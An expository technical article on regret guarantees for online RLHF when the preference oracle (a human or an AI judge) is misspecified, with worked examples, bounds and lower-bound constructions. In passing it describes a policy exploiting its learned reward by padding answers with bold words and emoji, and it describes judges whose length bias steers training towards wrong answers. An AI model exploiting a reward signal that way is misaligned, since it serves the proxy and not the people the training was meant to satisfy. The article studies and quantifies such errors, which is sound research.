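# Regret guarantees in online RLHF when the preference oracle is misspecified

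## What is a regret bound in online RLHF, and what does it assume about the preference oracle?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model fitted to many such choices gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-reward responses. Offline RLHF uses an existing dataset of comparisons. Throughout training, online RLHF collects new comparisons of responses generated by the current version of the language model.

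A preference oracle is whatever decides which of two responses is better during training, and it is often a machine. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, allows the oracle to be either a human labeler or a scoring model. A judge is an automated oracle, either a reward model or a second language model that grades the first. Theoretical guarantees for online RLHF are usually regret bounds, which are upper limits on the total loss an algorithm accumulates while learning what the oracle prefers.

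### One round of the problem

Theorists treat online RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. "Bandit" refers to slot machines: a gambler must find the best of several machines while paying for every pull of a bad one. "Contextual" means that each round comes with a prompt, and "dueling" that the gambler never sees a payout, only which of two machines did better. A round goes like this:

1. A prompt x arrives at random.
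2. The learner produces two responses, a¹ and a².
3. The oracle picks one of them.
4. The learner refits its estimate of the reward to all comparisons so far, and computes from it the policy for the next round.

A policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The two responses in a comparison can come from different policies. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training.

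Learning needs some link between rewards and picks. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a¹ beats a²) = σ(r(x, a¹) − r(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95%. So the worse response sometimes wins through ordinary noise, even when the oracle is perfect. The win probability depends only on the difference in reward, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

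Comparisons provide information about the reward only where the winning probability changes with it. κ (kappa) is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur, and *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) assumes κ > 0 because without it the maximum-likelihood estimate need not converge to the truth. The slope at a difference z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0, about 0.2 at z = 1, and about 0.00005 at z = 10. A response ten points ahead wins 99.995% of its comparisons and one eleven points ahead wins 99.998%, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. Regret bounds often contain a power of 1/κ, which makes them exponential in the range of the reward, as *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) points out. Many of the theorems below assume rewards between 0 and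 1, so κ is about 0.2 and can be treated as a constant, but this no longer holds when the reward range grows.

### The KL-regularized objective

The learner does not simply maximize reward. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a policy that chases the estimated reward can end up where the estimate is wrong. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold words and emoji because the learned reward happens to score them highly. The standard remedy is a penalty on departure from the reference policy:

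J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another. The parameter η (eta) is the inverse strength of the penalty, so a large η means weak regularization. The objective has an exact solution, the Gibbs policy:

π_r(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(η · r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with rewards half a point apart. With η = 1 the Gibbs policy gives the better one 62% of the probability, and with η = 10 it gives it 99.3%. The optimum is always random to some degree. For a sense of scale, Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that the best penalty weight for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model from OpenAI, was around 0.01 to 0.02.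 That corresponds to an η of 50 to 100.

### Regret, and what a sublinear bound means

Let π* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward and π_t the policy that the learner plays in round t. Cumulative regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A learner that never improves loses about the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the average loss per round tends to zero. Leaving constants aside, a bound of √T allows a total loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, while a bound of log T allows a total of about 9, or 0.0009 per round. These bounds hold with high probability for every true reward in the class that the learner considers. They still allow bad rounds late in training, but not many.

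KL-regularized regret is a somewhat unusual loss. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that the loss in one round equals (1/η) · KL(π_t ‖ π*). It is therefore zero only when the learner reproduces the whole optimal distribution, including the right probabilities for mediocre responses.

### Why the penalty turns √T into log T

Without the penalty, the usual regret rate for dueling bandits is √T. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) and *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) both contain bounds of this order. When the number of responses is constant, no algorithm can improve on the 2024 bound in the worst case.

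The reason is that an unregularized learner can put all its probability on the wrong response, so if its estimate of a reward difference is off by Δ, it can lose up to Δ. A typical error after t rounds is around 1/√t, and these errors sum to about 2√T over T rounds. With the penalty, the same error shifts the policy only slightly. For two equally likely responses with nearly equal rewards, an error of Δ shifts the log-odds by ηΔ, and by the identity above, the loss is about ηΔ²/8. Squared errors are around 1/t, which sum to about log T.

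In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out when regret is logarithmic in the simplest case, with K possible responses, no prompts, and numerical rewards as feedback. When η is below √(T/K), regret is at most of order ηK log²T, and no algorithm can beat roughly ηK log T. When η is above √(T/K), the best possible regret is about √(KT). With 4 responses and a million rounds, the threshold is η = 500. Logarithmic regret therefore requires a penalty that is strong enough for the number of rounds. They also note that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularized regret might not do well on ordinary regret, since a strong penalty makes the two objectives very different.

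### The logarithmic bound, step by step

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the first regret bound of this kind for general reward classes. The 2024 paper on sharp analysis, by most of the same group, had shown that about η/ε samples, instead of the usual 1/ε², are enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum. Unlike the 2025 theorem, that result required the reference policy to have good coverage, meaning that data sampled from it had to determine the reward of every response.

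It does assume realizability: the true reward belongs to the class of N candidate reward functions from which the learner picks its estimate. (For infinite classes a covering number replaces N.) Each round, their algorithm KL-UCB fits a reward R̂ to past data by least squares, adds a bonus b(x, a) that is large where the data leave the reward uncertain, and plays the Gibbs policy for R̂ + b. With high probability its regret satisfies

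Reg(T) = O(η · log(N T) · d),

where d is the eluder dimension of the class.

The bonus is an instance of optimism, the old bandit principle of acting as though uncertain options were as good as the data permit. It has a second job in this proof. Earlier analyses bounded each round's loss by about twice the bonus, having thrown away the terms that came from the KL penalty, and the sum of bonuses grows like √T. Bai and colleagues arrive at a √T bound for the KL-regularized objective by much this route. Zhao and colleagues keep the KL terms. They write the loss as a function of whatever reward generated the policy, and this function is flat at the true reward, so that the loss comes out as a product of two errors. The difficulty is that the product involves a policy somewhere between the optimal one and the one actually played, and the learner has no data from such a policy. Because R̂ + b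 is at least as large as the true reward everywhere, the awkward terms have a favorable sign, and the in-between policy can only do less damage than the played one. This leaves

loss in round t ≤ 4η · E[b(x, a)²], with a from the policy actually played.

It remains to add up the squared bonuses, and this is where the eluder dimension comes in. Take a new prompt and response. Among all pairs of candidate rewards R₁ and R₂, find the largest value of

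|R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √(λ + Σ (R₁(xᵢ, aᵢ) − R₂(xᵢ, aᵢ))²),

where the sum runs over past data and λ is a small constant. A large value means that two candidates which roughly agree on everything so far still disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension is the largest total that the squares of these values, each capped at 1, can reach over T rounds. Roughly, it counts how often new data can surprise the learner. For K separate responses it is of order K log T. For rich classes it can be very large, and a bound proportional to d may then have little content at any realistic T.

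Zhao and colleagues proved these results for absolute rewards, where the learner observes a noisy number for each response. They justify this choice with reasoning tasks, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, and say the results readily extend to preferences with techniques from dueling bandits. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) confirmed this, at least for Bradley-Terry feedback with rewards between 0 and 1. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, they prove a bound of order min(ηd, √(dT)), up to logarithms, for an optimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons.

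The extension still requires careful choice of which pairs the oracle compares. Li and Yan examine VPO, an existing optimistic method, on a problem with three responses of reward 1, 0 and 0. VPO draws both responses from its current policy. Optimism pushes it towards the two poor responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. It then compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 0.16, the loss stays above one half in every round after the first, up to about exp(η · r_max)/2 rounds, where r_max is the assumed range of the reward. For η · r_max = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds, even with a flawless oracle.

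### Greedy sampling and bounded regret

Wu and colleagues showed that the bonus is unnecessary. Their learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and plays the Gibbs policy for that estimate. This works because, for rewards between 0 and 1, every Gibbs policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response that the reference policy can produce. Regret is again logarithmic in T, but the bound has a factor exponential in η.

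Wang and colleagues then removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound, leaving order η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N T). Any two Gibbs policies differ by at most a factor e^(2η), so bounding the error under past policies, which the data make possible, also bounds the error under the policy that matters. The greedy bound is better when e^(2η) · log T is smaller than d. At T = 5,000, this requires d above 63 for η = 1 and above 3,400 for η = 3. At η = 50, the factor e^(2η) exceeds 10⁴³, which makes the greedy bound useless in practice. The simulations are too small to settle much. Wu and colleagues found greedy sampling slightly worse than optimism at η = 1, with six responses. Wang and colleagues, using three responses and numerical rewards, found it substantially better at small and moderate η but worse at large η.

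Kang's result looks stronger still because regret stays below a constant however long training goes on, but it uses a different criterion. "Temperature-zero" regret ignores the randomized policy that the learner plays and counts only the reward lost by taking the single response that the learned reward ranks highest. This loss is zero once the right response is ranked first, while KL-regularized regret continues to accumulate. The theorem requires realizability, a compact reward class, and a margin, meaning that under every candidate reward, the best response must beat all others by some fixed amount. In Kang's simulation, with six responses and 200 rounds, the cumulative loss levels off after about 100 rounds. Kang chose a problem with a clear margin for this simulation and notes that the fitted class as a whole violates the margin condition.

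| Result | Feedback | Loss that it bounds | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* | comparisons | reward, no KL penalty | √T |
| Bai and colleagues | comparisons | KL-regularized | √T |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | numerical rewards | KL-regularized | η · d · log(N T) |
| Wu and colleagues | comparisons | KL-regularized | log T, with a factor exponential in η |
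| Wang and colleagues, greedy | either | KL-regularized | η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N T) |
| Wang and colleagues, optimistic | comparisons | KL-regularized | min(ηd, √(dT)), up to logarithms |
| Kang | comparisons | reward lost by the top-ranked response | constant |

### What the theorems assume about the oracle

Each of these results assumes a single true reward function, usually written R* or r*, that is used both to generate the oracle's answers and to score the learner's policies. This setup combines three assumptions.

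A regret bound assumes that the oracle's answers come from one fixed reward, which already simplifies human preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population in which each annotator may have a different reward function, and the pooled answers need not fit any single reward. The bound also assumes that the reward is realizable, meaning that it lies in the learner's class. A third assumption, that this reward is the one people care about, is not used in any proof, which is probably why papers seldom state it. It is needed only when a reader takes low regret to mean a good outcome for the people whose preferences the learner was meant to satisfy.

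When a judge supplies the preference labels, let r_H be the reward behind human preferences, r_J the reward behind the judge's answers, and r_t the learner's estimate at round t. Let π_H and π_J be the optimal policies under r_H and r_J. Training on the judge's answers moves r_t towards r_J, up to the usual constant for each prompt. The theorems then bound judge regret, which is the total shortfall of the played policies from π_J, measured under r_J. Human regret is the total shortfall from π_H, measured under r_H. Converting a bound on one into a bound on the other requires a further argument about how far apart the two rewards are.

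Things can go wrong in three separate places, and the remedies differ.

Suppose the oracle is a judge biased toward length. A short, correct answer has a human reward of 0.6 and a long, wrong one 0.4, but the judge adds 0.5 to the long answer's reward. With η = 10 and equal reference probabilities, π_H gives the correct answer 88% of the probability, while π_J gives the wrong one 95%. More comparisons bring the learner closer to π_J. Every assumption in the proofs can still hold, including realizability, which may be easier to secure for a judge than for people because the learner's designer can give the learner the same architecture as the judge. The reward bias ε measures the largest gap between r_J and r_H, after removing a constant for each prompt, and the probability bias δ measures the largest gap between the judge's and people's preference probabilities.

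**The learner's class may be too small.** For example, the oracle may be a careful human, while the learner can represent only rewards that depend on length. Realizability then fails, so the step in each proof that bounds the estimation error no longer holds. The learner needs a richer class rather than more data. The error of the best function in the class is ζ (zeta). *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies this problem for KL-regularized learning.

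Some feedback is wrong only some of the time, as when an annotator misreads the instructions for an afternoon or an attacker flips a batch of labels. The corruption budget is the total amount of wrong feedback over all rounds, measured either as C, the number of flipped labels, or as ω (omega), the sum of errors in preference probability. If the budget stays fixed as the number of rounds T grows, the good labels eventually outweigh the bad ones, but if it grows in proportion to T, they may never do so. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of comparisons could be in either position, because its errors may all come from one bad week, or they may recur every time a certain kind of prompt comes up, which is really a bias.

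## What does low regret against a judge imply for human preferences?

More labels do not average out a judge's recurring errors, so it matters how much human regret those errors cause. This is fairly easy to work out if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r_H, the judge's choices follow it with reward r_J, and r_J lies in the learner's class, so that the regret theorem applies to the judge. Part of the human regret per round then shrinks as the learner estimates the judge's preferences better, while the rest adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the learner does.

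### The loss of a policy by either standard

Let J_H(π) be the KL-regularized objective with r_H as the reward, and J_J(π) the same objective with r_J. The policy π_H maximizes J_H, and π_J maximizes J_J. The earlier formula for the loss in one round is a standard identity, and it holds for any policy π, whatever produced it:

J_H(π_H) − J_H(π) = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_H).

The proof is short. For a single prompt, the Gibbs formula gives log π_H(a) = log π_ref(a) + η · r_H(a) − log Z_H. KL(π ‖ π_H) is the average of log π(a) − log π_H(a) when π generates the response, so

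KL(π ‖ π_H) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − η · E_π[r_H] + log Z_H = log Z_H − η · J_H(π).

The left side is zero at π = π_H, so log Z_H = η · J_H(π_H). Dividing by η and averaging over prompts gives the identity. The same argument with r_J gives J_J(π_J) − J_J(π) = KL(π ‖ π_J)/η.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* contains this proof. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) use the identity in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* to compare two ways of training on preferences. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the identity in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* for a policy that is optimal for one reward but scored by another, which is the position of a policy trained on a judge.

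Because of the order of the two policies inside the KL divergence, the loss is large when π often produces responses that π_H almost never would, and modest when π leaves out responses that π_H often produces. If π_H splits its probability evenly between two good responses and π only ever produces one of them, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If instead π_H produces a bad response with probability one in a million and π produces it half the time, the divergence is 6.2 nats.

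### Where play settles

Judge regret Reg_J is the sum of KL(π_t ‖ π_J)/η over all T rounds, and human regret Reg_H is the sum of KL(π_t ‖ π_H)/η. If Reg_J grows more slowly than T, the average divergence from π_J tends to zero, so over a long run the learner plays a policy very close to π_J in nearly all rounds. For instance, a judge regret of 40 after 10,000 rounds with η = 2 means an average divergence of 0.008 nats, and the divergence can exceed 0.1 nats in at most 8% of rounds.

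To see what this means for people, let g = r_H − r_J be the judge's error on each response. The logarithm of π_J/π_H is −η · g plus a constant for each prompt. Splitting log(π_t/π_H) into log(π_t/π_J) and log(π_J/π_H) then gives an exact formula for each round:

human loss = judge loss + KL(π_J ‖ π_H)/η + (E_{π_J}[g] − E_{π_t}[g]).

The judge loss vanishes on average, by the regret theorem. So does the last term, because it compares the average of g under two policies that become nearly the same. The middle term does not depend on t at all. Average human regret therefore tends to

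L = KL(π_J ‖ π_H)/η.

This permanent loss is zero only when π_J and π_H are the same policy. Du and colleagues show, for rewards that are linear in a set of features, that changing the reward leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged only if the change is the same for every response to a given prompt. A judge that scores all answers to medical questions 0.3 too low does no harm, because the error cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. But a judge that scores long answers 0.3 too high changes the policy on every prompt that has both long and short answers.

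### An example with two responses

Take one prompt with two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and let η = 2. People's rewards are r_H = (1, 0), so they prefer the first response 73% of the time. The judge's rewards are r_J = (0.6, 0.4), so it picks the first response 55% of the time. The judge ranks the two responses correctly but understates how much better people find the first.

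π_H gives the first response a probability of 0.881, and π_J gives it 0.599. The divergence KL(π_J ‖ π_H) is 0.256 nats, and dividing by η gives a loss of 0.128 per round. This is the net effect of two changes. The expected human reward falls by 0.282, from 0.881 to 0.599, while the KL penalty falls by 0.154 because π_J stays closer to the reference policy. Over 10,000 rounds the loss adds up to about 1,280.

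For comparison, the ηK log T lower bound of Ji and colleagues is about 37 for two responses and 10,000 rounds, ignoring the constant. By the same rough estimate, after only about 160 rounds the judge's bias adds more regret, measured by human preferences, than learning does.

Training on this judge is better than not training. The reference policy falls short of π_H by 0.217 per round, and training on the judge closes 41% of that gap. Training on the length-biased judge from the earlier example, where η was 10, is worse than not training. By human standards, the reference policy loses 0.043 per round and π_J loses 0.184, so a learner with zero judge regret ends up more than four times as far from the human optimum as one that keeps the reference policy.

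Human regret can also rise as judge regret falls. In the first example, a policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.7 has a judge loss of 0.011 and a human loss of 0.058. As the policy improves by the judge's standard, this probability falls towards 0.599 and the human loss more than doubles.

### Two bounds on the permanent loss

Usually nobody knows r_H well enough to compute L, and at best one can bound the judge's error. The reward bias ε is such a bound. Once a constant is subtracted for each prompt, g lies between −ε and ε. In the first example, g = (0.4, −0.4) and ε = 0.4.

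The simpler bound on L is linear in ε. Changing the reward from r_H to r_J changes the value of any policy by at most ε, once the constant is gone. π_J beats π_H under r_J. Under r_H it can therefore lose by at most ε for each of the two policies, so that

L ≤ 2ε.

Shi and colleagues get the same result from what they call the performance difference lemma. Applied to a judge, the lemma is an exact formula,

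L = E_{π_H}[g] − E_{π_J}[g] − KL(π_H ‖ π_J)/η,

and the linear bound follows from dropping the last term. The linear bound can be nearly exact when the penalty is weak. With r_H = (0.79, 0) and r_J = (0.39, 0.40), ε is again 0.4. The judge has the order slightly wrong, and as η grows π_J puts all its probability on the worse response, for a loss of 0.79 against a bound of 0.8.

With a stronger penalty one can do better, because an objective is flat near its maximum, and a small mistake about where the maximum lies costs very little. To make this precise, move the reward gradually from the judge's to people's: r_λ = r_J + λg, with λ running from 0 to 1, and let π_λ be the Gibbs policy for r_λ. The second derivative of log Z along this path is η² times the variance of g under π_λ. KL(π_J ‖ π_H) is the amount by which log Z at the end of the path exceeds the straight-line prediction made at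 its start, which gives

L = η · ∫ (1 − λ) · Var_{π_λ}(g) dλ, with λ from 0 to 1.

A quantity that lies between −ε and ε has variance at most ε², and the weights 1 − λ integrate to one half. Hence

L ≤ ηε²/2.

In the example, the quadratic bound is 0.16, the linear bound is 0.8, and the true loss is 0.128. The quadratic bound is slightly above the true loss because the variance of g falls along the path, from 0.154 under π_J to 0.067 under π_H, as the policy becomes more certain of the first response.

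Much of the recent theory uses this integral or something close to it. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) bounds the loss from a badly estimated reward by the mean squared error under a policy on such a path. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* also uses the optimism bonus to replace the policies along the path with the one the learner plays. That replacement requires the errors to all have the same sign, and there is no reason to expect this of a judge's errors. The bound on L doesn't need the replacement, because ε already covers every response.

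The quadratic bound is smaller when ηε < 4. The penalty weights reported for InstructGPT put η between 50 and 100, so ε would have to be below 0.08 at η = 50 or 0.04 at η = 100, on the reward scale used in training. The quadratic bound therefore helps mostly when the penalty is fairly strong or the judge is very good. Both bounds also treat every response alike. The integral counts the judge's error only on responses that the policies between π_J and π_H produce, so a judge that is accurate on those, even if not elsewhere, may cause much less loss than ε suggests.

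### From judge regret to human regret

The learner never plays π_J exactly, so a bound on human regret also has to cover the last term of the three-part formula, the difference between the averages of g under π_J and π_t. Pinsker's inequality does this. It states that two distributions p and q can disagree about the probability of any event by at most √(KL(p ‖ q)/2). Since g varies by at most 2ε, the last term is at most 2ε · √(KL(π_t ‖ π_J)/2). Write ℓ for the judge loss in that round. The three terms together are then at most

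ℓ + ηε²/2 + ε√(2ηℓ) = (√ℓ + ε√(η/2))².

Summing over rounds with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Reg_H ≤ (√Reg_J + ε√(ηT/2))².

The argument behind the linear bound works for any π_t as well, and gives

Reg_H ≤ Reg_J + 2εT.

The squared bound is smaller than the linear bound when the judge is accurate, the penalty is strong and the learner has mostly converged. Specifically, ηε must be below 4 and the average judge regret per round must be below (2 − ηε/2)²/(2η). With η = 2 and ε = 0.4, that threshold is 0.64 per round, which is easy to meet. With η = 50 and ε = 0.02, it is 0.0225, so the linear bound may be better early in training. When ηε is 4 or more, the linear bound is always at least as good.

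Suppose the learner in the example has a judge regret of 40 after 10,000 rounds. The squared bound gives a human regret of at most 2,146, and the linear bound gives 8,040. If L is also known to be 0.128, the three-part formula puts human regret between 814 and 1,826. The width of this range comes almost entirely from the last term, which can add or subtract about 506. Judge regret scales with the square of the distance from π_J, while the last term scales with the distance itself, so human regret can still shift substantially when judge regret is small.

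If Reg_J is of order log T, human regret equals L · T plus or minus a term of order √(T log T). The improvement from √T to log T due to the KL penalty is therefore mostly lost, even in the part of human regret that does not grow linearly. Estimation errors that fall evenly on both sides of r_J would largely cancel in that term. But optimistic algorithms deliberately add a bonus to every estimate, with larger bonuses for rarely sampled responses, and I know of no general reason why the effects of these bonuses should cancel too.

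Inserting the bound of Zhao and colleagues for Reg_J makes the role of the penalty visible. Leaving out constants, human regret is at most

η · (√(d · log(N T)) + ε√(T/2))²,

where d is again the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate rewards. Both the cost of learning and the cost of the judge's bias are proportional to η. If the learner's class misses r_J by ζ, judge regret itself acquires a similar term, of order ηTζ².

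Pinsker's inequality also bounds the loss in human reward alone, without the KL penalty. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses it for rewards between 0 and 1, where the expected rewards of two policies differ by at most √(KL/2). In the example, this bound is 0.36, and the true drop in human reward was 0.28.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the loss

Even a cleverer learner cannot detect and correct the judge's bias from the judge's labels alone. An example with two possible worlds is enough to prove this.

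In the first world, people's rewards for the two responses are (1, 0), as before. In the second, they are (0.2, 0.8), so people prefer the second response 65% of the time. The judge's rewards are (0.6, 0.4) and ε is 0.4 in both worlds. The labels the learner sees therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the learner's choices.

Let p be the probability the learner's policy gives to the first response. The optimal p is 0.881 in the first world and 0.231 in the second. Between these values, raising p lowers the loss in the first world and raises it in the second. The best compromise is p = 0.582, where the loss is 0.141 per round in both worlds. Any other choice does worse in one of them. Because KL divergence is convex, the average loss over many rounds is at least the loss of the averaged policy, so varying the policy over time doesn't help. Every learner therefore loses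 at least 0.141 per round in one of the two worlds, or about 1,410 over 10,000 rounds. Converging to π_J gives a per-round loss of 0.128 in the first world and 0.154 in the second, which is close to the best any learner can do.

The same construction shows that the quadratic bound has the right constant. Suppose the judge is indifferent between two equally likely responses, but people prefer one of them by a margin of 2ε, and the learner cannot know which. The learner's best strategy is to play both equally often, which gives a loss of log cosh(ηε)/η per round. This loss is very close to ηε²/2 when ηε is small and approaches ε, half of the linear bound, when ηε is large.

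Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a statistical argument. If the judge's deviation from the human reward can take any form the reward can take, the judge's labels identify only the sum of the two, so all information about the human reward alone has to come from human labels.

The argument fails only if the learner knows in advance what kind of mistake the judge makes. In the first world, the judge's only error is understating the difference by a factor of five, so a learner that knew this could multiply the judge's rewards by five and recover π_H exactly. In the second world, the same correction would raise the loss from 0.154 to 0.477 per round.

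### Changing the penalty does not remove the problem

Since the bounds are proportional to η, a stronger penalty seems like an easy way to lower them. The table gives the loss per round by human standards in the two worlds, both for a policy that has converged to π_J and for the untrained reference policy.

| η | Bound ηε²/2 | First world, π_J | First world, π_ref | Second world, π_J | Second world, π_ref |
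|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.154 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.013 | 0.465 | 0.585 | 0.265 |

At η = 0.2 the loss is small in both worlds because the strong penalty keeps both optimal policies near the reference policy. In the first world, people could gain at most 0.025 per round from training. Training on the judge still forgoes 64% of that gain, more than the 59% it forgoes at η = 2.

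When the penalty is weak, the outcome depends heavily on whether the judge's ranking is correct. At η = 20, π_J gives the first response a probability of 0.98. In the first world this is nearly right, and the loss is only 3% of the available gain, far below either bound. In the second world the loss is more than twice that of the reference policy. Training on the judge is worse than no training in the second world at every η in the table, and the judge's labels cannot be used to determine which world the learner is in.

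### From preference probabilities to rewards

All of this depends on ε, which nobody observes directly. But one can estimate the probability bias δ, the gap between people's preference probabilities and the judge's, by showing both the same pairs. Converting δ into a reward bias requires inverting the logistic function.

For a given pair, let z_H and z_J be the reward differences for people and for the judge. By the mean value theorem, σ(z_H) − σ(z_J) equals z_H − z_J times the slope of σ at some point between them. The slope is at least κ, so |z_H − z_J| ≤ δ/κ. This holds for every pair of responses, which means that the judge's error g varies by at most δ/κ over the responses to a prompt. Subtracting the midpoint leaves

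ε ≤ δ/(2κ).

The permanent loss is therefore at most the smaller of δ/κ and ηδ²/(8κ²). Conversely, a small reward bias always means a small probability bias, because the slope of σ is never above one quarter and so δ ≤ ε/2.

In the first world, δ is 0.18, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the conversion gives ε ≤ 0.46, not far above the true value of 0.4. The bound gets much looser as the reward range grows, because κ shrinks roughly like e^(−B), where B is the largest possible reward difference.

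| Largest reward difference B | κ | Bound on ε when δ = 0.01 | δ needed to guarantee ε ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.0090 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.75 | 0.0013 |
| 7 | 0.00091 | 5.5 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 110 | 0.0000091 |

The last row is uninformative because two rewards with a range of 10 can never differ by more than 10 after removing a constant. Verifying δ to the accuracy in the last column would take a very large number of human comparisons.

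Many of the regret theorems assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem by keeping ε to at most about 2.5 times δ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this assumption also means that no response ever beats another more than 73% of the time. People surely agree more often than that when one answer is correct and the other is gibberish. A response that wins 99% of its comparisons needs a reward lead of 4.6, where κ is about 0.01.

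Shi and colleagues found the same small slope in their analysis of online DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its training objective matches the true one up to an error term, and their bound on that term has the slope of σ at large reward differences in its denominator. They then trained GPT-2 Large with rewards scaled by 0.4, 1 and 4, and online DPO fell further behind ordinary RLHF as the scale increased. Their experiment doesn't involve a biased judge, but it suggests that a large reward range also causes trouble in practice.

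The loss from a hidden reward error depends on the reference policy. Suppose people prefer one response to another 99% of the time and the judge prefers it 99.9% of the time. The probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the reward differences are 4.6 and 6.9. With η = 1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, π_H gives the better response 99% of the time, π_J gives it 99.9% of the time, and the loss is only 0.007 per round. If the reference policy instead produces the better response 1% of the time, π_H gives it 50% of the time and π_J gives it 91% of the time. The loss is then 0.39 per round, nearly sixty times as much, even though the judge and δ are the same.

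## What carries over when preferences do not fit any reward function?

The conversion from judge regret to human regret assumed that human and judge preferences each fit a reward, r_H and r_J, but they may not. A reward model scores each response separately, so its preferences always fit a reward. But a language model that compares two responses side by side can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and so can a group of people voting by majority.

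### Mixed and cyclic preferences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward difference, so the log-odds of a beating c are the log-odds of a beating b plus those of b beating c. Pooling labels from people with different preferences breaks this rule. Suppose half the population is indifferent among three responses a, b and c, and the other half has rewards (6, 3, 0). Each half follows Bradley-Terry, and in the pooled labels a beats b and b beats c 73% of the time each. If a single reward function fit those two win rates, a would beat c 88% of the time, but in the pooled labels it does so 75% of the time.

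*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates this problem with two annotators who favor different kinds of response. A model fitted as if there were only one missed regions that one or the other annotator strongly favored.

Pooled preferences can also run in a circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently:

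- The first person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂.
- The second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁.
- The third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃.

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, since y₁ would need a higher reward than itself.

Combining two Bradley-Terry groups with opposite rankings can produce a preference cycle, which no reward function fits. Suppose 40% of people have rewards (6, 3, 0) for a, b and c, and 60% have rewards (0, 1, 2). Then 54% of choices favor a over b, 54% favor b over c, and 53% favor c over a. The first group's preferences for a over b and b over c are strong enough to outweigh the larger group's. Its preference for a over c is stronger still, but it already chooses its preferred option 95% of the time in the other two comparisons. That probability has little room to rise, so the larger group's preference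 for c over a prevails.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit converges to

A learner can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to such labels. With enough data, maximum likelihood finds the reward whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones over the pairs the learner queried. In the example with the indifferent half, a learner that compares only a with b and b with c fits both win rates perfectly and rates a higher than c by 1.95 points. A learner that queries all three pairs equally often rates a higher than c by only 1.42 points, and its predictions are wrong for every pair.

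Munos and colleagues prove that if both responses in each comparison come from the same policy π, the fitted model reproduces every response's true win rate against π. The highest reward therefore goes to the response most likely to beat a response sampled from π. They also prove that if the fit is imperfect for some π, another policy with the same possible responses leads to a different reward.

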